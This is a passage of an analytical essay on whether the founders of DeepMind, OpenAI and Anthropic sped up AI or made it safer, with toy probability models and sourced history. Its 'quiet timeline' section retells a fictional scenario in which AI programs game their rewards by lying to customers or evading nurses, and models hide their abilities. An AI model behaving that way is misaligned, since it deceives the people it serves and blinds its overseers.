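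Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* also leans towards the view that a race was inevitable. According to the book, Hassabis hoped the best researchers would work in a single team, a little like the Manhattan Project, but the egos that AI attracted made this impossible. The book also says OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Anthropic had in fact built such a product. This looks like independent invention, except that Anthropic's founders had learned much of their trade at OpenAI.

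Mallaby's book reports the view that competition between the United States and China made competition among American companies almost impossible to stop. A LessWrong reviewer who admired the book was not convinced, and was unsure whether the view was Mallaby's or Hassabis's. The reviewer points out that countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. Much of the book also shows Musk and Altman setting off a race for reasons that had nothing to do with China. On this reading, China was an excuse for a competition that people wanted anyway. The reviewer is probably right about motives in 2015, but even if the race began because two men distrusted each other, others might have started one later.

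### An illustration: how long until the next lab?

If the disagreement is mostly about when a similar lab would have appeared, a simple model helps show how much the timing matters.

Suppose a lab had never been founded, and groups capable of founding a similar one arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year. "At random" means that the chance of a group arriving next month is the same however long the world has already waited. If each year is divided into n short periods, the chance that no group arrives in a given period is about 1 - r/n. The chance that none arrives in t years, or nt periods, is therefore about (1 - r/n)^(nt). As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(-rt), where e is about 2.718. The average wait for a substitute is 1/r years.

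| Substitute groups per year (r) | Average delay | Chance of no substitute within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 8% |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 29% |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 61% |

The rates are invented, but in every row the chance that no substitute has appeared falls towards zero over time. Someone who believes the top row and someone who believes the bottom row can therefore both truthfully say that a similar lab was bound to appear. They would still disagree about whether the founder made such a lab appear two years earlier or ten. Much of the dispute about whether founders were replaceable is about the value of r.

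We could use the middle row to show what happens if we remove more people. Suppose r was 0.5 but half of the possible founding groups had got the idea from Yudkowsky's circle. Removing one founder would then cause an average delay of two years, while removing the whole circle would halve the rate and double the delay to four years.

The rate was also probably not constant. The 2012 result and the sale of DeepMind, for example, may have encouraged other people to try. Suppose r was 0.1 for four years and 0.5 after that. A lab that disappeared at the start of the four years would take about 4.6 years on average to replace, while one that disappeared at the end would take two. With these made-up numbers, a founder in 2010 matters more than twice as much to timing as an equally able founder in 2014.

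Three more labs with similar aims, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, appeared in the 13 years after DeepMind, which would put r at about 0.23 a year and the average delay at a little over four years. But the founders of all three were reacting to an older lab, so this history is weak evidence about a world without the older lab, and the true rate could be much lower. It could also be higher, because DeepMind employed people who might otherwise have founded a lab of their own, and it may have persuaded others that they were too late. Clancy describes the same difficulty with inventions, where the people who could have reinvented something hear that it exists and do something else.

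The model also assumes that groups arrive independently, as Merton's mathematical model did for discoveries. Li and colleagues found that Merton's model fitted none of the four data sets they tested it on. Most discoveries had few discoverers and a small number had a great many, as one would expect if people crowd into a subject that others have made exciting. If labs behave like this, an average delay is a poor guide to when a similar lab would have appeared. Without DeepMind, there might have been no similar lab for a long time and then several at once.

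### A lab is not a discovery

The weakest point in this view is the step from discoveries to companies. Newton and Leibniz could both find calculus because it was there to find, and they got the same answers despite using different notation. There is no similar right answer to what an AI lab should be like. Its founders choose whom to hire, what to work on, who owns it and when to release its models, and two competent groups could make each of these choices differently.

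*Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (Diamond, 2026) makes a related criticism of economists who explain new technology as a steady recombination of what already exists. In their model, the probability that a plausible combination will be worth anything is fixed. Diamond objects that this rules out human influence by assumption. The probability should depend on funding, laws, and how clever and persistent the inventors are. Likewise, r isn't fixed, because a persuasive founder who makes investors take AGI seriously raises it for everyone who comes after him. Diamond supports his case with stories about people such as Steve Jobs, Musk and Thiel. But he picked people who seem to have made a difference, which biases his evidence in the opposite direction from lists of multiples.

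Mathematics is a better test, since it has both discoveries and schools. Clancy describes how the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov began important work on probability in the 1930s and then drew talented students to Moscow for four decades. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, started a new field of his own. The United States had many good mathematicians, but they did far less in these areas than one would expect from their number. When the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that its researchers had worked extensively on problems like one that had stumped him for 20 years. So a person who builds an institution can affect what hundreds of people work on for decades, even in a subject where the answers are the same for everyone.

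The labs' founders had this kind of influence. Mallaby reports that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, while Sutskever liked OpenAI because it respected engineers. DeepMind underestimated the gains from scaling (training larger models on more data with more computing power) and fell behind for a while. A substitute for DeepMind that opened two years later, run by engineers who had no preference for elegant science, might have reached large language models first. If so, AI could have developed faster without Hassabis, despite the two-year delay.

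## The view that founders changed the labs' character more than their existence

Many people who defend the labs accept that somebody was going to try to build AGI. They think it was worth having risk-minded founders do it instead of people who would have worried less, even if this hardly changed the date. One LessWrong commenter remembers expecting, about ten years earlier, that AGI would come from finance, or from Google, Microsoft or Facebook, which the commenter thought would build it for money without considering the danger. Compared with that, the commenter considers the lead of DeepMind and OpenAI a clear win and credits Yudkowsky for it.

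As chips got cheaper, some company would probably have trained large language models sooner or later. But that company would not have had to hire people to study how such models might escape control, or give outsiders a say in how it was run. Those choices depend on who is in charge. Without founders who worried about the risks, AI might have come a few years later, but few people would have spent those years preparing for it.

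### A quiet timeline

In 2025 a LessWrong contributor wrote a short alternative history in which Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried about AI. In this history, nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

In a scenario without these founders, the 2012 breakthrough still happens, but companies take years longer to buy graphics chips in bulk. Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, for traffic routing and advertising auctions instead of televised Go matches. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, still comes from machine translation research. But nobody calls the technology "general" or, at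 first, tries to make the models as large as possible.

In this scenario, cloud-computing companies start selling access to large language models in 2021 as one more piece of office infrastructure. The models are roughly halfway between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which in reality OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. The sellers treat harmful answers as the customer's problem. They consider RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model on human judgements of its answers, expensive compared with adding a list of banned words. By 2023 they offer to "align" a model with a customer's brand, meaning they make its tone more consistent. Hobbyists with stolen data are the first to find that much larger models work much better, and the big companies quietly copy them.

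In 2025 things start to go wrong, but the failures are too small to alarm anyone for long. A telecoms company rewards its customer-service program for closing complaints quickly, and the program learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. A hospital program that writes discharge plans learns to avoid nurses' questions by using jargon, which the nurses copy out without fully understanding. The companies add monitoring or a new template and carry on. When someone publishes a collection of such failures in 2026, engineers read it as a list of bugs. Nobody concludes that a more capable program might also pursue the wrong goal, with worse results.

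The models reach the scale of GPT-3.5 in 2025 and GPT-4 in 2026, each about three years later than in reality. Chips are much better by then, so a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. In 2027 the companies spend billions on far larger models and use them internally. Outsiders think progress has stalled, and nobody notices that the models are hiding some of their abilities. By 2028 this world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of AI overtaking human researchers in 2027. People now see safety as urgent, but probably too late.

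The surge comes from an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or ideas that allows sudden fast progress once someone exploits it. If that is realistic, the founders shortened the world's time to prepare by less than the three-year gap suggests, and they gave people more years to get used to weaker models.

The author says that none of this is evidence. The scenario shows that a slow start could lead to a faster and less careful finish, but not how likely that is. The surge also depends on ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, licensing its technology to several chip companies after pressure from European regulators, so that they can all expand production. This has little to do with the missing founders. The author explains that nobody saw the machines as a bottleneck worth protecting. That might be true in such a world, but the regulators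 would still have had to push for the deal and ASML to accept it.

Commercial pressure also produces some safety work in the story. By 2026 companies are using RLHF to reduce complaints and selling the result as "variance control". A few labs fund research into keeping programs to their intended goals, because failures cost them money. The substitutes therefore do part of what the real labs did, but a few years later.

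In the comments, the author defended the claim about the missing vocabulary. One commenter suggested that the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, might have rediscovered large language models, and that suicides among users might then have led politicians to ask how to give the models human values. The author replied that Replika's original technology didn't scale well and that the company had soon switched to a model based on GPT-2. The commenter eventually called their own idea implausible, since nobody had done much about Meta's badly behaved chatbots in the real world.

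The author also thought companies would have discovered chain-of-thought prompting but treated it as a clever trick, and would still have regarded the model as a parrot. They would have fixed its mistakes with more tests, as they would for any software. Some intelligent people still think of language models this way after years of hearing the arguments, which is decent evidence that people don't automatically arrive at the idea of alignment once they have a capable model. Even the commenter who guessed that AI would have been only six months to a year behind expected less work on alignment, so the two disagreed much more about the pace of AI than about the character of the labs.

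### Karnofsky and the OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended on this partnership rather than on what the money would buy. It disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, though it thought OpenAI had since moved closer to its own view. It also thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks.

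Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that OpenAI had contributed to AI progress and hype, and that having less time to prepare was bad. But he thought OpenAI had also set important precedents. He guessed that without OpenAI another company would be doing similar things, and said OpenAI was probably much more interested in the risks of advanced AI than that company would be. He called the matter "highly debatable" and treated the grant as a separate question, because much of its purpose was to gain a role in OpenAI's early decisions.

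He was right to separate them. The grant could have made OpenAI more careful or done nothing to improve it, whether or not the world was better off with OpenAI than with its substitute.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who had gone back through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky thought it was effectively certain that OpenAI would have got going without the grant. OpenAI would more likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm somewhat sooner, or its first donors would have given more.

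Another commenter thought $30 million could still have mattered, because research of this kind depends on luck. The commenter compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, where one ball in a hundred is a winner. A lab with $100 million can make 100 draws, so its chance of at least one winner is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Another 30 draws raise that to about 73 per cent. A lab with $1 billion already has a chance above 99.99 per cent, so 30 more draws add almost nothing. OpenAI's founders had pledged $1 billion, so the effect of the grant on its progress depends on how much of that pledge they would have paid if OpenAI had needed it.

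The benefits are harder to check. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to concrete differences at OpenAI. One forum commenter remembered a member of its staff saying that it had, but that confidentiality agreements kept her from describing the differences. Another said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. That is plausible, but any conscientious director with his views would have tried to do the same, and it doesn't show that the leaders then acted differently.

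Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI mainly gained social approval from Open Philanthropy's grant. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, so people who worried about AI could take it as a sign that OpenAI was on their side. If that persuaded some of them to work there, the approval could have sped up AI more than the money did. A forum commenter who liked the grant accepted that such recruits had probably sped up AI, but thought most would have worked at OpenAI anyway.

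Karnofsky was far from neutral. When he made the grant, he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both did research at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, later noted that his wife was Anthropic's president, and according to its *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he now works there too. He knew OpenAI unusually well, so his opinion of the lab is worth something, but he could only guess about the company that would have replaced it, which nobody could observe.

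### Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

Anthropic's founders made a similar comparison when they started the company. In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, cautious developers should lead its development, because otherwise less cautious ones will.

How persuasive this is depends partly on one's view of how alignment research works. One defender of the labs on LessWrong could imagine training a language model to be both intelligent and aligned, but couldn't imagine an alignment method that worked independently of any particular kind of AI. If that is right, researchers need capable models to study, and extra years without them would help little. People who see alignment as a theoretical problem would value those years much more, because theorists could use them without a large model.

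A critic asked the same defender what difference Dario Amodei's concern about AI had made when he and his colleagues were scaling up OpenAI's GPT models. The defender conceded that releasing GPT-3 had sped up AI with no direct benefit to safety, but still thought it was better for large models to arrive before chips improved further. That is a fairly weak answer for Anthropic's purposes, because it would justify anyone who trained large models early, including someone with no interest in safety.

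The argument also leaves open how cautious a developer has to be. Safety work takes time and money, and a lab that spends too much on it may fall behind and lose the position that was supposed to justify building AI. A lab can therefore claim to be doing good while being only slightly more careful than its closest competitor. Founders also judge their own caution, so the next group of worried employees could use the same reasoning to start another lab.

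Karnofsky has argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the AGI race isn't a coordination failure, whereas Ngo thinks a large part of it was. If Karnofsky is right, the argument for Anthropic is much stronger, because Anthropic couldn't have prevented the race by staying out.

### Why safety advocates left the labs alone

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander admitted it looked odd that people who feared AI had not campaigned against the companies building it, and he tried to explain why. He compared the situation to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmentalists all went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored and become a coal baron.

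He worried mainly that a campaign would most damage "the companies most capable of feeling shame". When he wrote, those were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because their staff knew people in AI safety and took the field's arguments seriously. If those labs slowed down, or their employees quit in protest, the lead would pass to companies just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook got it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever alignment methods existed by then, even if that required some sacrifice, whereas Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about extinction "irresponsible". When he considered regulation that would slow every American company, he added a third possibility, that China would get it in 2048.

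There were practical reasons too. The labs paid for real safety teams, gave them access to the latest models, and were listening to a proposal for a common policy on publishing dangerous results. Most AI researchers were neutral or friendly towards safety, and Alexander feared that a campaign would make them see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

Alexander said he had made up the dates. He added that the real choice might be between 2030 and 2060, and that 30 extra years might change alignment research so much that even sceptics would pay attention. The concession matters because almost everyone would accept a slightly less careful company in exchange for enough time. The disagreement is over how much time a campaign would have gained.

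His argument is also about labs that already existed. Facebook was close behind by then, so it was reasonable to worry about handing it the lead. That doesn't show that founding DeepMind in 2010 was wise, when there may have been no company close behind. Alexander said OpenAI's founders couldn't claim to have been avoiding a race, since they had probably started one with DeepMind, and he still didn't fully understand their thinking. He thought the safest situation was a single careful team with a clear lead, because it could study its models without hurrying. If so, founding a second careful lab can make the first hurry and take less care.

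### When the view fails

Founders who feared AI did good on balance only if they brought AI forward very little, made their labs much more careful, and kept out labs that would have been worse. A calculation shows why all three conditions are needed. Let s be the chance of catastrophe with the substitute lab, and f the chance with the founders' lab if both had the same time to prepare. Suppose the founders brought AI forward by d years, and each lost year of preparation adds c to the chance. Then they reduced the danger only if s - f is greater than c × d. In the table, c is one percentage point, and all the figures are invented.

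| Case | Substitute (s) | Founders' lab (f) | Years lost (d) | Founders' total (f + c × d) | Effect of founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 12% | 8% | 1 | 9% | 3 points safer |
| Large effect on timing | 12% | 8% | 6 | 14% | 2 points worse |
| No effect on conduct | 12% | 12% | 1 | 13% | 1 point worse |
| Equally careful substitute | 8% | 8% | 1 | 9% | 1 point worse |

Another LessWrong commenter thought that even if people worried about AI had given AGI research a ten-year head start, a world without them would have reached AGI less than four years after ours, because its engineers would have had cheaper chips and could have caught up quickly. The commenter considered several labs that at least claimed to care about safety a decent trade for a few lost years. Someone who expected a delay of decades would reject that trade.

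The founders' effect on conduct is easy to overstate, because competition and customers push labs in the same direction whatever their founders believe. A careful lab has to release products when its competitors do, and business customers make even a careless lab stop its models from producing output that would embarrass them. The labs could therefore differ much less than their founding statements suggest.

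People who hold this view seem to have thought least about what would have taken the labs' place. Facebook is the usual example, but an early DeepMind might have been replaced by a university group with little money, or by nobody for some years. Google and Microsoft were also among the companies that the LessWrong commenter feared would build AGI, yet Google bought DeepMind and Microsoft became a major investor in OpenAI. Alexander thought Google was already taking away DeepMind's independence. If the feared companies end up controlling the careful labs, or at least funding them, then founding those labs did less to keep these companies from building AGI than it first appears.

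It is also hard for founders to have a large effect on conduct but only a small one on timing. Founders who took AGI seriously enough to hire safety researchers were also more willing to spend heavily on building it. In the quiet timeline, companies neglect both alignment and large models because nobody there believes in AGI. The view is therefore most plausible for founders who arrived after others already believed in AGI, as Anthropic's did in 2021. But several of Anthropic's founders had been among the people at OpenAI most concerned about safety, so any gain at Anthropic has to be weighed against what OpenAI lost when they left.

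## Whether DeepMind depended on Hassabis, Legg and their backers

Of the three labs, DeepMind is the most likely to have needed its particular founders, because they had no earlier AGI lab to react against. Altman and the Amodeis could each point to a company they distrusted, but in 2010 Hassabis and Legg had to convince people that AGI was worth attempting at all. In UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby recalls that DeepMind started before AI could recognise a picture of a cat.

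Most of the detail about the founding comes from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on accounts from people who had fallen out or competed with him, including Suleyman and Sutskever. Mallaby is therefore a good source on what Hassabis wanted. He is no better placed than others to know what would have happened without Hassabis, and biographers rarely conclude that their subjects were replaceable.

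### Legg's thesis

Legg finished his doctorate in Switzerland in June 2008. His thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), is about AIXI, his supervisor Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that learns to act as well as possible in any environment where a general learner could do so. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, and most of the thesis is theory.

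Legg waited until the last few pages to ask whether building intelligent machines was a good idea. He repeated Good's argument that such a machine could design better ones and leave human intelligence far behind, which might bring great wealth or some kind of nightmare. Without claiming that this was coming soon, he argued that even a small chance of it in the foreseeable future justified preparing early, because people usually work out the ethics of a technology only after it has caused problems.

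So Legg was worried before he met Hassabis, and he knew of others who were. He described Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, as perhaps the leading organisation working on safe AI, though he noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. Two years before DeepMind was founded, he also listed the speakers at the institute's 2007 conference, including Thiel, who would become DeepMind's first backer.

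Other people could have raised the same concern. Legg mentioned Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. But none of them was likely to start an AI company, and Legg complained that academics generally avoided the subject of truly intelligent machines. A substitute for Legg would have needed technical training, a belief that AGI was possible and some contact with the few people who agreed. Few people in 2008 can have met all three requirements.

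Legg's reasons for thinking AGI feasible were less unusual. A human cortex has roughly 10^14 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a cell can fire about 100 times a second, which gives a crude figure of 10^16 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 managed 10^15. Legg reckoned that if the estimate for the brain was 100 times too low, people would have to wait ten years for a fast enough machine. Many people could have done this calculation, for which Legg cited Moravec and Kurzweil, but far fewer were prepared to base a career on it.

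### Hassabis and Legg in London

According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis met Legg at a lecture on AI safety. The Lecture List (2009) advertised a public talk by Legg at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October 2009, but that may not have been the same lecture.

David Silver was a more obvious partner for Hassabis than Legg. Silver was a programmer Hassabis knew from university, and they had run a video-game company, Elixir Studios, together. Elixir promised a political simulation with hundreds of distinct characters, spent years failing to make it run on the computers of the time, and eventually folded. Silver had already quit, exhausted. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, he was still resentful about Elixir when Hassabis wanted to start an AI company, so Hassabis turned to Legg. Silver later joined DeepMind, and his knowledge of reinforcement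 learning helped it build the system that learned to play Atari games, which DeepMind presented in December 2013.

This suggests that Hassabis could have found another scientist, perhaps by waiting for Silver to recover. But Silver could not have given him Legg's contacts, which led to DeepMind's funding.

It is harder to imagine Legg starting DeepMind without Hassabis. Hassabis had founded a company before, though it failed. Legg had worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before returning to academia, where he won a Swiss research grant. In his thesis he thanked the Swiss National Science Foundation for its support, because many funding agencies would not pay for such speculative work. Without Hassabis, he would probably have kept looking for agencies that would.

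Hassabis also wanted AGI long before he met anyone in Yudkowsky's circle. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Hassabis had been determined to build superintelligence from about the age of 17, and that Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had convinced him in his late teens that computers could one day do whatever a brain does. When Ferriss asked whether Hassabis would have built DeepMind without reading *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who saves humanity, Mallaby said "He would've done AI anyway" and pointed out that Hassabis read it only at around 30. This is good evidence that Hassabis's ambition was his own, but Mallaby was not addressing whether anyone would have funded it.

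### The Summit and the first money

Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. According to Millicosm, Legg introduced him there to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

Yudkowsky's introduction looks like the easiest link to replace. Thiel had helped start the Summit, both DeepMind founders were speaking at it, and Legg had won a C$10,000 prize from Yudkowsky's institute for his research. If Yudkowsky had been absent, Kurzweil or almost anyone else from the institute could have introduced them, or Hassabis could have approached Thiel himself. The Summit would have been much harder to replace, because it brought a rich investor together with people who took AGI seriously. Yudkowsky had spent a decade building the institute behind it, and that work probably mattered more to DeepMind than the introduction did.

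DeepMind might have struggled to find other backers if Thiel had said no. Hassabis was pitching a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. According to McDowell (2026), he told an audience at Stanford that the few venture capitalists who heard it in 2010 were "quite confused".

A few refusals from confused investors are only slight evidence that Thiel was irreplaceable. Suppose Hassabis had pitched 20 more investors after Thiel. If one investor in 50 would have backed the company, his chance of at least one acceptance would have been 1 - 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. If one in ten would have backed it, his chance would have been about 88 per cent. Five refusals in a row do little to show which case is closer to the truth, because they would happen 90 per cent of the time in the first case and 59 per cent of the time in the second.

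Mallaby told Ferriss that DeepMind's first round was $2 million at a valuation of $4 million, so the investors got half the company. Founders with several offers don't usually sell half their company for $2 million, so Hassabis probably either had no other serious offer or didn't expect one soon.

Thiel liked DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else did. He thought that if the partners at his firm, Founders Fund, voted on investments, they would choose dull companies that nobody objected to, so he let individual partners back their own convictions. Hassabis convinced one of them, Luke Nosek, who flew to London for board meetings and came back excited. Colleagues who had not been there stayed sceptical and asked what the product would be. Hassabis found the question maddening because he thought AGI would transform every product.

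A substitute investor would therefore have had to be open to unpopular ideas and work at a firm where one enthusiast could overrule the rest. Such investors existed, but a founder in London with a confusing plan and one failed company would have had trouble finding them.

Tallinn has said that his fund took no part in DeepMind's first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, although many accounts name him and Thiel as the people who paid for its start. The first round would have gone ahead without him. Someone else could probably have covered his share of the later rounds, unless his involvement persuaded other investors to join.

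The correction also weakens the claim that DeepMind's early backers funded it because they feared AI. Tallinn, who had the clearest record of investing out of fear, came in after the first round, as did Musk, who invested to keep an eye on the technology. Thiel had funded work on AI risk, but his recorded reason for investing in DeepMind was that it was a good contrarian bet.

### Science, and fear

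Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis thinks of himself as a scientist who wants to understand nature better than Newton and Einstein did. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, he says he is spending his life on AGI because he is convinced it could be among the most beneficial technologies ever invented, if people build and deploy it responsibly.

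The contrast between Hassabis as the scientist and Legg as the worrier is too simple. Hassabis told Mallaby that he saw himself as Ender, the boy in *Ender's Game*, which is odd for a pure scientist. He also shared the Singularity crowd's hope for a single team of the best researchers. The Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer* presents him as having tried to prevent the race he is now in.

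Still, Legg was much more explicit about extinction. In 2011, the year after DeepMind's founding, he said AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity within about a year of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said nobody had a good estimate. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He also worried that if large companies or governments secretly panicked about AI, they might start an arms race.

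Yet he didn't think people could make AGI safe before they had learned to build it. Researchers disagreed about what intelligence was and had no idea how a human-level system would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its dangers to be shaky. If he was right, people who feared AGI had a reason to work on it. This argument was convenient for the founder of a new AGI company, but he had spent years on the mathematics of intelligence before he founded it.

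Neither founder seems to have needed fear to want AGI. Without that fear, Hassabis would still have had the ambition he had held since he was 17, and Legg would still have had AIXI. But there might have been no Summit, so fear mattered to DeepMind's existence mainly because it provided a place where two obscure researchers could meet someone with money.

### Who else was trying

Legg's thesis is a useful guide to what a substitute might have looked like, since he surveyed the other ways of building intelligent machines before he had a company to promote. The efforts he described mostly copied the brain:

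- Numenta, a company that Jeff Hawkins started to turn theories of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, into AI.
- Blue Brain, a project in Switzerland that used rat tissue to calibrate a computer model of a single column of cortex and hoped eventually to simulate a whole human neocortex.
- A group at IBM that had simulated 8 million neurons and 50 billion synapses, about the scale of a mouse's cortex, at a seventh of real speed. It hoped to extract useful AI algorithms from the model.

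None of these grew into a frontier lab. If they had received DeepMind's money and talent instead, neuroscience might have advanced further and AI might have developed more slowly.

Vicarious is the best candidate for a direct substitute. Dileep George, a co-founder of Numenta, started it in California in 2010 with Scott Brown to build human-like general intelligence. Founders Fund backed Vicarious too. In 2012 Brown was a guest in Thiel's start-up course at Stanford, and *Peter Thiel's AGI discussion in his startups class* records him saying that AI researchers should treat their work with the reverence due to bombs or super-viruses. He thought a sudden takeover by machines was unlikely.

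So DeepMind was not the only AGI company started that year with a founder who at least talked about danger. But Vicarious is poor evidence of what would have happened without Thiel, because it had his firm's money as well. It also did much less than DeepMind. It raised $40 million in 2014 from investors including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, later concentrated on robots, and became part of Alphabet in 2022. Without DeepMind, it might have attracted some of the people and attention that DeepMind got, but probably not all of them. It was committed to its own brain-inspired approach while most of the talented young researchers were moving to deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

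The large technology companies were the other possible substitute. Jeff Dean, Andrew Ng and others started the team that became Google Brain in 2011, and in 2012 it trained a network that learned to detect cats from unlabeled YouTube images. At the end of that year Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid for a company consisting of Geoffrey Hinton and two students, and Google won with $44 million. Facebook hired the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun to run a new lab in December 2013.

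None of this spending required a belief in AI risk or help from Hassabis, but none of it required a plan to build AGI either.

Google might have come to pursue AGI anyway. The LessWrong *Book review* credits Google's founders with a better grasp of AI's future than Sundar Pichai, who became chief executive in 2015. Larry Page had the money and a strong team, and he was the most likely person to start an AGI lab in the mid-2010s without fear of superintelligence. He thought that worrying about AI replacing humanity was prejudice in favour of our own species. But he and Sergey Brin had become less active in the company, and by about 2017 Hassabis was in conflict with Pichai, who was thinking in shorter terms. Google Brain could quite possibly have remained an excellent lab serving Google's products for years.

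### The bids of 2013 and 2014

By late 2012 Thiel had lost interest in investing more in DeepMind because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The LessWrong reviewer finds "too mainstream" a bizarre complaint for that date. It would be if Thiel meant AGI, but it makes more sense if he meant AI generally, because the image-recognition breakthrough had come a few months earlier. Mallaby told Ferriss a slightly different version, in which Founders Fund promised to lead the third round and then, at the last minute, decided not to lead it but still invested some money.

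DeepMind's staff was growing and becoming more expensive, and Hassabis was spending half his time in California asking for money, which he hated. So he decided to sell the company.

Musk wanted to buy DeepMind, but his boasting to Page about his small stake had drawn Google's interest. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Zuckerberg, because Zuckerberg seemed to think AI no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. It was doubtful whether Musk could raise enough money without Thiel's support, whereas Google could credibly promise the computing power. Hassabis also bargained for an independent committee to oversee AGI and a ban on weapons work. Mallaby estimates that Google put nearly $10 billion into DeepMind's research over the next ten years, about 5,000 times the first funding round.

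The offers to buy DeepMind were for a working team, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened in 2010 without Hassabis, Legg and their backers. Google's interest also came partly through Musk, who was one of those backers. Facebook bid the most, but it failed Hassabis's test because Mark Zuckerberg ranked AI alongside 3D printing. He would also have been in charge if Facebook had started its own equivalent of DeepMind.

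### Existence, timing and safety orientation

Whether a company like DeepMind would have existed without its founders depends on how closely it had to resemble DeepMind. A rich company would still have done first-rate deep-learning research, since Google was doing it within a year of DeepMind's founding. There would also still have been a start-up seeking general intelligence, since Vicarious was one. But without Hassabis, there probably wouldn't have been a company by 2014 that openly aimed at AGI, employed many of the best researchers in the field and had billions of dollars behind it. He would have been the hardest person to replace, because he had the ambition, had already run a company and could make people like Nosek and Musk believe him. Legg comes next, mostly because of whom he knew. Nosek and Thiel mattered a great deal in 2010 but much less by 2013.

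Thiel's loss of interest gives a rough measure of the delay. He looked for unpopular ideas, and to him AI went from contrarian to mainstream in little more than two years. DeepMind can't have caused much of that change, because it didn't show its Atari results until the end of 2013. Hinton and his students were mainly responsible. So if Hassabis had failed to raise money in 2010, he could probably have raised it in 2012 or 2013. If he had never tried, it could have taken longer for someone like him to come along, perhaps five years or more, although this is a guess. A late starter would also have had to compete for staff with Google and Facebook, which were by then paying enormous sums for the same few people. It might have sold itself sooner than DeepMind did, or never have grown large enough to attract a buyer.

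DeepMind's concern for safety depended more on particular people than its existence did. A corporate substitute would almost certainly have cared less about safety at first. Ng, for example, later compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A start-up from the same circles as DeepMind might have cared about as much, as Brown's remark suggests, but it would have drawn on the same small community. Without Legg, Hassabis would probably still have hoped for one careful project, and Suleyman, who pushed hardest for an ethics and safety board at Google, would still have been interested in nearer dangers. But the study of how to keep AGI under control would have lost its main advocate at DeepMind. By Ngo's recollection, Legg set up the company's team for it.

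## Whether OpenAI and Anthropic depended on their founders

By 2015 the founders of a new AGI lab no longer had to explain why anyone would want one. Google had bought DeepMind the year before, and OpenAI's founders could offer their lab as the alternative. Their reasons are also easier to check than Hassabis's, because many of their emails are now public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from 2015 to 2022, some from exhibits in Musk's lawsuit and others from OpenAI's blog, and its compiler checked every one for accuracy. Some passages are redacted, and one reader warned that powerful people settle important matters by phone, which leaves no record.

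### The proposal of May 2015

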